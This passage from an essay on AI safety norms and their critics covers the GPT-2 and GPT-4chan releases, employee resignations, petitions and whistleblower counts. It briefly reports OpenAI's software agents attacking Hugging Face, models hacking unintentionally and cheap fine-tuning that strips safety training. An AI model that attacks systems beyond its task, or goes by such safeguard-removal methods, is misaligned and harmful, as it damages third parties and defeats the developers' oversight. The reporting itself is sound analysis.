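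Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replied to the argument that superintelligence is a long way off by saying that working out how to make it safe might take even longer. That is a good reason to start research early, but not to withhold a model that is harmless today. Misuse is a bigger problem for LeCun's argument, because a model can help somebody break into a computer network or make a pathogen even if it has no drive to dominate and lacks human-level understanding. The leading safety frameworks set thresholds for that kind of help.

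Events in 2026 have most weakened the premise that no existing system warrants special precautions. Meta, where LeCun had worked for twelve years, delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The White House accord commits its signatories to watch for models that hack without anyone intending it. These decisions do not prove that the models are dangerous, since companies and governments can overreact, but they make the premise much harder to defend. LeCun's prediction about the ultimate limits of language models is still unresolved.

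Defenders of open weights also argue that openness makes AI safer. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published a joint statement saying so in October 2023, and LeCun and Ng both signed it. As in software security, they argue that when anyone can examine a system, more people look for its faults, and researchers outside the leading laboratories can study it and develop defences. Many people who work on AI safety accept this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists distributing power, reducing single points of failure and making safety research easier among the benefits of open-weight models.

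The comparison with software is imperfect, however, because security patches usually protect the people who install them, whereas a malicious user of an open-weight model has no reason to install a safer version. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards with little money or data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers did this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to subvert a model's training. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through the developer's own customization service. Keeping a model's weights closed therefore doesn't guarantee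 that its safeguards will hold, but the developer can shut down such a service.

Many participants in this debate now accept marginal risk as the test for a release, meaning how much it would raise or lower a danger compared with closed models and other technologies that people can already use. An open model that trails the best closed ones may add very little risk. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, although it wanted the government to be able to act if models improved. The Singapore Consensus describes open-weight models as much more capable and popular than a year earlier, so the 2024 conclusion is a poor guide to the newest ones.

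*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Dan Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that open weights have clear benefits but calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. A few months later, Wang joined Meta, the company most associated with open weights, to lead its AI work, so this view has had a senior supporter there. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. People who favour openness because it usually improves safety could accept that proposal, but people who think weights should always be public could not.

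These researchers also argue that strict norms entrench large companies. Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. A start-up that cannot afford to train a large model can build on one whose weights are published. Under a norm against publishing weights, it would have to buy access from a few suppliers.

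Lawmakers can reduce this effect by writing rules that apply only to the largest developers, as California has done. A danger may also be real even if a company benefits from exaggerating it, and companies on both sides of the debate have a financial interest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of closed models, and Nvidia and Meta as supporters of open ones. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who wants to run a downloaded model.

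The premise that withholding a model strengthens the company that keeps it has held up best, and nothing in 2026 has refuted it. Even someone who thinks a particular model is too dangerous to publish can accept this.

### The case that the norms guard against the wrong harms

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that the letter calling for a pause was aimed at the wrong harms. DAIR (2023) published their statement days after the letter. Gebru had founded DAIR, the Distributed AI Research Institute, after her disputed departure from Google. Bender was a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, where McMillan-Major was a doctoral student. Mitchell worked for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models that the letter's organisers cited.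 Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts were unhappy with the letter's use of their work.

The statement begins with harms that AI companies already cause or make worse, including exploiting workers, taking data without permission, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. In Popular Science, Bender added environmental damage from language models' energy use. Gebru and her co-authors argued that speculation about powerful digital minds draws attention away from these harms. They said it also helps the companies by making their products seem more capable than they are and shifting responsibility from the builders to the machine.

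They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products do. They supported the letter's proposals for marking synthetic media, and they wanted the people most affected by AI, including gig workers, artists and immigrants, to have a say in decisions about it. LeCun and Ng, by contrast, would leave much more to developers.

DAIR's argument that one concern crowds out another is debatable. The 2023 White House commitments covered both discrimination and severe risks, and a law requiring companies to document their training data could help with both. But political attention is limited, and the 2026 accord's narrower list of dangers gives the argument some support.

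The statement's dismissal of severe risks as hypothetical is now less convincing than its other claims. A model that breaks into a computer network does damage whether or not anyone regards it as a mind. Gebru and her co-authors could concede this and keep most of their case, because a real risk can still get too much attention.

Arvind Narayanan, a tenured computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, compare AI to electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Electricity was a powerful technology, but it took decades to change the economy because factories and offices had to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, which would give societies time to adapt.

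Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers cannot make a model safe by changing the model alone, because the same output may be harmless or harmful depending on how somebody uses it. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster. They would therefore put more effort into defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and software updates, an approach they call resilience. They think confining powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone else badly prepared if the controls failed.

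Like LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of restricting open weights, but their main complaint is that safety efforts should focus elsewhere. The difficulty with their position is that a criminal can start using a new AI system without anyone's approval, while a hospital may take years to adopt one. They reply that defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. That is plausible for software, which its maker can patch within days, but less reassuring for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

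### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full 1.5-billion-parameter version. It feared that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its results.

Researchers in the field normally shared their models, and OpenAI's peers criticized its decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative and wrote that many suspected a bid for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the decision would hurt students and researchers with the fewest resources while doing little to stop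 malicious users from building a copy. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that they were not confident the good uses would outnumber the bad, and that OpenAI might give vetted researchers access.

Hugh Zhang made the fuller case against OpenAI in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He accepted that society should suppress access to some dangerous technologies, but thought GPT-2 was not one of them and that secrecy would itself do harm.

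OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a medium-sized version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Meanwhile, several people tried to replicate it. Connor Leahy, a student, spent about 200 hours and several hundred euros on his attempt, using free computing power from Google. He announced that he would publish his copy on 1 July and invited anyone who disagreed to change his mind.

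Three OpenAI researchers spoke to Leahy for an hour without persuading him. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, then convinced him that GPT-2 itself mattered less than the precedent. Leahy concluded that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

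Leahy lost little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, because it performed poorly. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he published its scores on tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. On one test, LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47, which was worse than the previous record of 99 cited in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He called his restraint mostly symbolic. Nobody seems to have threatened him, and the attention of well-known researchers may have been a reward for a student who had expected them to ignore him. He said that discovering his copy's weakness had made him more inclined to publish it, so a wish to hide a failure does not explain his decision.

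Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues to release a full-sized replica of GPT-2 before OpenAI had published its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, they put the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had again supplied. They had no previous experience with language models, and they reasoned that if they could do it, so could many others. They also thought that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

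No one has documented a penalty for their defiance. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) celebrated the dataset they had made for the project. By then, the dataset had almost 500,000 downloads a month.

In 2025 OpenAI itself described its treatment of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage, who had left the company, disputed this, saying the staged release was an early case of the gradual deployment OpenAI now recommends and that many security experts had been grateful for it. He worried that the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

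GPT-2 did no serious harm that anyone has identified, and Willison (2024) noted that by 2024 a comparable model cost about $20 to train. The lack of harm does not make the precaution unreasonable, since nobody could have been sure of it in advance. The Brown replica is better evidence for the critics. Two students reproduced the model in about six months despite the embargo, so OpenAI could only ever have delayed access briefly.

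### GPT-4chan

Three years later, many researchers united against Yannic Kilcher for releasing too much. Kilcher ran a popular YouTube channel about machine learning and was chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a start-up. In June 2022 he published a video about a model he had trained on posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Many posts there are racist or antisemitic. Mellor (2022), in *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'*, says he used 134.5 million posts. Kilcher started from an open model from EleutherAI, a research collective that Leahy had co-founded in 2020.

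Kilcher then used the model to run bots that posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board within a few days. He also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The most detailed account is in The Gradient (2022), where Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student, also criticises what Kilcher did.

In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer had no objection to training or testing such a model but asked why Kilcher had let it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and safety researcher, replied that no ethics board would let researchers expose teenagers to generated abuse without their consent. She proposed requiring researchers to apply for access to the model, as they do for sensitive medical data.

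Kilcher's defence was, in effect, that the norms were too strict. He asked for one concrete harm that his model made possible but existing models, or a simple list of swear words, did not. He described the project as a prank and said that users of that board expected bots and foul language. He also pointed out that he had not released the bots' code.

His question is essentially the marginal-risk test, which experts now widely accept. Kurenkov reasonably answered that Kilcher had supplied a model already tuned to produce hate speech, along with code for running it, and so had saved a would-be harasser most of the work. But this answer addresses only the decision to let people download the model. The 30,000 posts had already appeared, and Kilcher had not tried to get consent from the people who read them.

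Hugging Face first disabled the online demonstration but kept the model available for download, because its chief executive thought researchers could learn from it. The company then restricted access to the model and finally removed it. By that time people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and at least one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

On 21 June, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning Kilcher, and by 5 July it had 360 signatures. They accepted that someone might have good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it. They objected that Kilcher had deployed the bots deceptively, and they wrote that his actions "deserve censure".

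The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, managers at Meta and Apple, and the chief executive of Cohere, an AI developer. Narayanan and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, also signed, as did Brundage and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. People who disagreed about catastrophic risk evidently agreed that researchers should not release abusive bots to an unsuspecting public.

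Liang and Reich also wrote that the AI community lacked norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly. Kilcher could fairly have asked which rule he had broken, though ethical standards for experimenting on people without their consent existed long before language models. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* also objected to the target, accusing the signatories of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" towards one independent researcher. The signatories risked very little by signing, since Kilcher had no power over their jobs or grants.

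They had little power over Kilcher's either. His Hugging Face profile lists him as a member of OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, and as an author of a research paper from 2023, the year after the letter. He may have lost invitations or collaborators without any public record of it, but the episode did not drive him out of the field. Oakden-Rayner received the worst personal treatment on record, including transphobic and other hateful messages, after criticising him. Kilcher condemned the messages.

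### Independence, prominence and what surveys show

Several of these critics were in a strong position to speak. Narayanan and Bender had secure academic posts, Ng had his own companies, and Gebru ran her own institute, though it needed donors. LeCun had a professorship and a Turing Award, but he hardly needed them to defend open weights, since Meta was releasing open weights at the time. Anandkumar's criticism of OpenAI did not conflict with Nvidia's interests either.

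Yampolskiy goes further, suggesting that many sceptics cannot judge the risk impartially because their salaries, shares and reputations depend on AI development. He reports that one paper on malicious AI prompted senior researchers to contact its authors, worried about its effect on funding for the field. Such interests may explain some of the scepticism within companies, but not Narayanan's. DAIR makes almost the same accusation against academics who supported the pause, calling them "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Even if both accusations are true, they do not show who is right about the risk.

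Leahy, Gokaslan, Cohen, McMillan-Major and Kapoor all challenged powerful companies or prevailing opinion as students, before they had secure jobs. Their cases don't fit the theory that independence produces dissent, though all except Leahy had more senior co-authors, which may have given them some protection.

Prominence explains the pattern at least as well as job security does. Journalists report LeCun's opinions because he is famous, and a little-known professor with the same opinions does not make the news. The well-known cases therefore cannot show whether people with secure jobs dissent more often than people without them. To find out, someone would have to count the people who stayed silent in each kind of job.

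Surveys put the same questions to famous and obscure researchers. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it had found mainly through conference programmes. About 56 per cent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. Among experts at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people more trusting or less willing to admit distrust, or people who trust companies may be more likely to work for them.

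*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey Severin Field ran during a fellowship on AI risk, had only 111 respondents. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources to achieve them. The least worried respondents also tended to know least about such ideas. Safety advocates may conclude that sceptics don't know the research, but sceptics could answer that people rarely study a subject they consider far-fetched.

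Another problem is that the researchers who choose to answer may not be representative. AI Impacts, a research group, obtained 2,778 responses to a larger survey in 2023, but only about 15 per cent of the researchers it contacted took part. These figures also don't measure how many researchers consider a particular norm too strict, since someone can want more regulation of AI companies and still think the companies should publish their models' weights.

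## Employees who say the commitments are too weak or not kept

Most of the employees who have criticised AI companies under their own names have argued that the companies' safety promises don't go far enough, or that competition will eventually make the companies cut corners. Most have not accused a company of breaking a particular promise.

To show that a company broke a safety commitment, an employee needs a specific written commitment and proof that the company did something else. Arguing that a commitment is too weak requires neither, because a company can keep a weak commitment and still be reckless. Many commitments are so vague that an employee who suspects a breach can show only that the company did less than people expected.

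### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that there was "a lot more to do" and said the company was committed to doing it, according to ABC News' *A former OpenAI leader says safety has 'taken a backseat'*. Altman could easily concede this because Leike was complaining mainly about priorities.

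OpenAI had, however, made his team a fairly definite promise. In July 2023 it announced that it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date to the team's research problem over the next four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Even if the sources were right, nobody could yet prove a breach, because the pledge had three years left to run and set no yearly minimum. OpenAI dissolved the team, saying that other research groups would carry on its work, and outsiders lost the obvious way to check whether the company was keeping the pledge.

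Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, left in the same period. According to VentureBeat, he said he had joined hoping that OpenAI would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and that it had not. He says he gave up shares so that he could criticise the company freely. He describes losing confidence in OpenAI, but his hope was not a public commitment that anyone could hold the company to.

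Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI or still did, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit themselves to four principles:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with shares that people already own;
- to give current and former employees an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
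- to let them raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories doubted that companies with strong financial incentives could police themselves, yet they asked those companies for four more voluntary commitments. Breaches of these would be easier to detect, because although outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company tests its models properly, an employee punished for speaking out knows it and has every reason to complain. A company that kept these four commitments would also make its others easier to check. OpenAI pointed to its existing channels for complaints and had already said it would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements that departing staff had signed.

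Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names. Five of the thirteen still worked at one of the companies, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, were anonymous. The fifth, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. Only two of the eight who had left were anonymous. These numbers are very small, but they fit the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation.

### The resignations of 2026

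Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her resignation in a New York Times essay. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on this material could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers, and it defended them as a way to pay for free access.

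Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but she argued that the company would come to depend on the revenue and would then have strong reasons to override the rules. She was clearly objecting that the commitment was too weak, since she predicted that it would fail and did not claim that it already had. The harm she described was less dramatic than the loss of control over AI that worried Leike.

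Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in the same week. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave no example of a promise that Anthropic had broken. The company dropped its pledge to pause two weeks later, but he did not mention the coming change in his letter.

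Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had worked in the field for three years, nearly all of that time at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first.

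Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not dismiss it as fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought a private company had no business taking such a gamble on everyone's behalf. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, reproduces much of his thread, including a more hopeful passage. Coxon believed that the recent attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own software agents had made an agreement between American developers more likely. He thought avoiding a global race might require greater sacrifices, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable.

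In an interview the day after he resigned, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He was afraid that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Admitting that he had not seen this happen narrows his case but makes it more believable, since someone trying to make the company look as bad as possible would be unlikely to volunteer it. His account is only weak evidence that Anthropic kept all its promises, because he had been there for four months and did not work on safety testing.

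Coxon reported no wrongdoing, so he was a dissenter but not a whistleblower in the usual sense, although he is called one in the headline on Mills' article. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which the resignation may or may not have prompted. Amodei and Coxon both wanted the industry to coordinate its pace, but they differed over whether a responsible person should keep building the technology in the meantime.

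### Employees who agreed in public and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's thread that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Aligning superintelligence means ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people act as people intend.

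Samuel Marks, who runs another Anthropic team, also wrote a thread. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said that researchers had methods for nudging a model towards better behaviour but no reliable way to align it. He stressed that he was speaking for himself, not the company.

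Nolan and Stanciuc published their articles on 9 September, too soon to show whether Hubinger or Marks faced any consequences. Consequences were less likely than their dramatic words suggest. Amodei himself had said in 2025 that things had a 25 per cent chance of going really badly, so Hubinger's estimate did not contradict his employer. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was riskier, because Anthropic justifies building advanced AI by arguing that it is more likely than its rivals to make it safe.

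Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, publicly objected to the subpoenas OpenAI sent in the autumn of 2025 to several non-profit groups that had criticised it. The subpoenas demanded, among other things, the groups' communications with Elon Musk. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was behind the groups. Achiam's complaint was about how OpenAI treated its critics, and so only indirectly about its safety promises. *Anonymous Sources*, published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI workers who want to report concerns, describes his objection as rare open dissent from a serving OpenAI employee. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved his team and made him its "chief futurist". AIWI does not link this to what he had said, and he was still at the company in July.

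Two other OpenAI researchers spoke out in September 2026. Mikita Balesni wrote that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone, almost exactly what Hubinger had said at Anthropic. Tomek Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces both posts. OpenAI dismissed both researchers and their colleague Jasmine Wang at the start of October, and all three dispute the company's stated reason.

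### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a much milder text than these September posts. They published it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

The statement's signatories say that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that progress will then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

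The signatories' statement implies that existing commitments are too weak, because it says that no company can be expected to hold back by itself. One signatory, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, said so outright in a comment beside her name, writing that the risks were "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone". The signatories did not accuse any company of breaking a commitment, and they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause".

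*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list made on the first day, contains 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. That evening, Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed, using employee numbers from LinkedIn and signature counts slightly later than the copy's. His figures appear in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

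| Employer | Signatories in the first-day copy | Share of the list | Trask's estimate of the share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not estimated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not estimated |

The list grew to 1,224 signatories a day later and 1,324 by the time Willison described it in early August. Jasmine Wang, who was still at OpenAI, later gave a total of 1,386 and said she was "guesstimating" that this was about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading companies.

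Wang's figure is a guess, as she said, and it looks too high. It would mean that these companies employ between about 13,900 and 17,300 people in total. Trask used LinkedIn to count more than 26,000 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division alone. The 1,386 people would be roughly 5 per cent of that number, and including Meta's staff would lower the percentage further. Trask's count is crude, because people are slow to update their LinkedIn profiles and it is hard to say who at Google works on AI. Wang could also be right if she meant only researchers and engineers. As thezvi notes, the proportion was much higher among the best-known people than among employees in general.

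### What a signature is worth

Anthropic announced its support for the petition, which Amodei and several of its other founders had signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and the company said the world would at some point need to pace AI development. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

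A signature is evidence of courage only if a timid employee would have been less likely to sign. At Anthropic, a timid employee had little to fear from signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which bore the chief executive's name, and might have found it more awkward to refuse. The contents also carried little risk, because the signatories asked something of the government and nothing of their employers. The people who signed the Right to Warn letter, by contrast, wanted companies to give up some of their power over staff. Some employees may have signed *Pacing the Frontier* before they knew that their company would back it. Any who did took a bigger risk, but the list of signatures has no dates, so they can't be identified.

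The signatories may have been sincere, but counting them all as dissenters would mean counting Amodei as a dissenter from Anthropic, the company he runs. Coxon also signed, and left Anthropic six weeks later because he thought it was behaving irresponsibly. Hubinger, Leike and Wang signed too.

Signing was probably a stronger act of dissent at Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The 62 Meta employees on the first day's list were therefore at odds with the man who controls the company, though Zhao's seniority may have given the others some protection.

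The comments are more informative than the signatures, though only 70 people left one. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was making catastrophe more likely by taking part in the race. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". But Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good.

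People with such different opinions could all sign the statement because the organisers had kept it modest. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it was "softpedaling" a serious chance that AI would destroy civilisation. But thezvi thought a blunter text would have lost signatories, and that the organisers got about as much as they could. Both may be right. More people will sign a statement that commits them to less, but readers can then infer less from the number who signed.

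The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected more harshly. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote of the executives on the list. They would answer that a rival would take their place, which is the premise of the statement. That answer is more convincing from an ordinary engineer than from Amodei or Pachocki, who have a lot of say over how fast their companies move.

### Who is missing

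According to thezvi, xAI is the company most conspicuously absent from the petition's list of signatories. In 2025, more than thirty current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about users asking its chatbot, Grok, for sexual material involving children. More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X later told the Washington Post that safety staff had repeatedly warned management about such material. Most of the people in both reports spoke anonymously. Employees who talk to reporters in confidence but don't sign a mild public petition may be afraid of their employer, though some may not share the petition's concern with automated research.

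The views of the roughly 95% of employees who did not sign are just as hard to interpret. Some will have disagreed with the statement, and others will have agreed but distrusted petitions or never heard of this one. Those who consider their company's commitments too strict had no statement to sign. A list like this therefore gives the minimum number of people willing to endorse its statement, but no estimate of how many would object to it.

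As with academics, the best-known employees who dissent are not typical of all who do. Nearly all those the public knows by name worked on research, and most worked on safety or on training the most advanced models. A recruiter or data annotator who resigns over a broken promise is unlikely to become famous for it, even if the complaint is better founded than Coxon's.

### Named and anonymous cases

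AIWI has tried to count anonymous insiders. It first searched for all known cases of whistleblowing at leading AI and technology companies and found more than seventy. It then focused on cases about AI safety or frontier companies, and by March 2026 it had published 22, of which six had named whistleblowers and 16 had anonymous ones. The anonymous cases were those AIWI judged to be about AI safety, out of 30 it had selected between March 2025 and February 2026.

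AIWI published more anonymous disclosures from a single year (16) than named cases from nearly a decade (6). These counts don't measure the ratio of anonymous to named whistleblowers in the industry, because AIWI chose which cases to include, has said that more will follow, and searched for named cases over a much longer period. The named cases also extend well beyond safety promises at AI developers. They include Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, and Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research on the harm its products did.

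A single case can involve several people. The Right to Warn letter counts as one named case, although thirteen people signed it, six of them anonymously. Most anonymous cases are news stories, with anywhere from one to more than thirty sources each. A few of the sources were not employees of AI companies. AIWI's entry on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon relies partly on government officials, and its entry on OpenAI's subpoenas includes Achiam and the heads of the non-profits, all of whom spoke openly.

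Several of the 16 cases are only loosely about safety. One is about the slow progress of Stargate, OpenAI's plan to build data centres, and another is about how xAI won a Pentagon contract. AIWI's summary attributes six of the cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list has seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. AIWI used only public information and did not contact the companies, so their side appears only where a journalist had already obtained it.

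Despite these faults, the list contains specific accusations, which the famous resignations mostly lack. In August 2025 an anonymous Meta employee gave Reuters an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and changed it. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days, and that it sometimes tested an earlier version than the one it released.

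The second accusation directly concerns a voluntary commitment OpenAI made at the White House in 2023 to test its models before release. The commitment set no minimum time, so testing for a few days does not break it. Testing a version other than the one released comes closer to breaking it. OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its tests faster and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the ones it released. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, supported the complaint that the tests were rushed, according to AIWI.

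The anonymous accusations are understandably more precise. An employee who describes a test or a policy in detail is probably disclosing confidential information, and so has good reason to stay anonymous. Employees who speak under their own names are safer talking about priorities and the future. Readers therefore learn few specifics from named critics and have to trust a journalist's account of the more detailed allegations.

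Anonymity doesn't fully protect employees, either. One of AIWI's cases is a report in The Information that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The company's security team could give it a news article to find out which employees had seen the leaked information. The report relies on a single unnamed source.

### Preference falsification

Preference falsification means saying in public what one does not believe in private. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term and used it to explain why unpopular governments can look secure until shortly before they fall. An employee who praises a safety framework to colleagues while thinking it worthless is falsifying a preference, which is different from saying nothing about it.

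Both habits make dissenters hard to count, because the decision to speak depends on what other people do. Suppose ten employees all believe their company has broken a promise, and each will say so once a certain number of colleagues have. The first needs nobody to speak before her, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, then the second, and eventually all ten have spoken.

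Now suppose that the second employee has just taken out a mortgage and will speak only after two colleagues have. The first employee still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so no one follows. An outsider counts ten dissenters at one company and one at the other, although the employees at both believe the same thing and the only difference is that one person has slightly more to lose.

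Many people who organise open letters talk about common knowledge. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI that many scientists and company leaders signed. The organisers explained that such concerns were hard to voice and that they wanted signatories to see how many others shared them. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, made the same argument for *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that people in different companies and countries could coordinate once they could all see that the others wanted to slow down.

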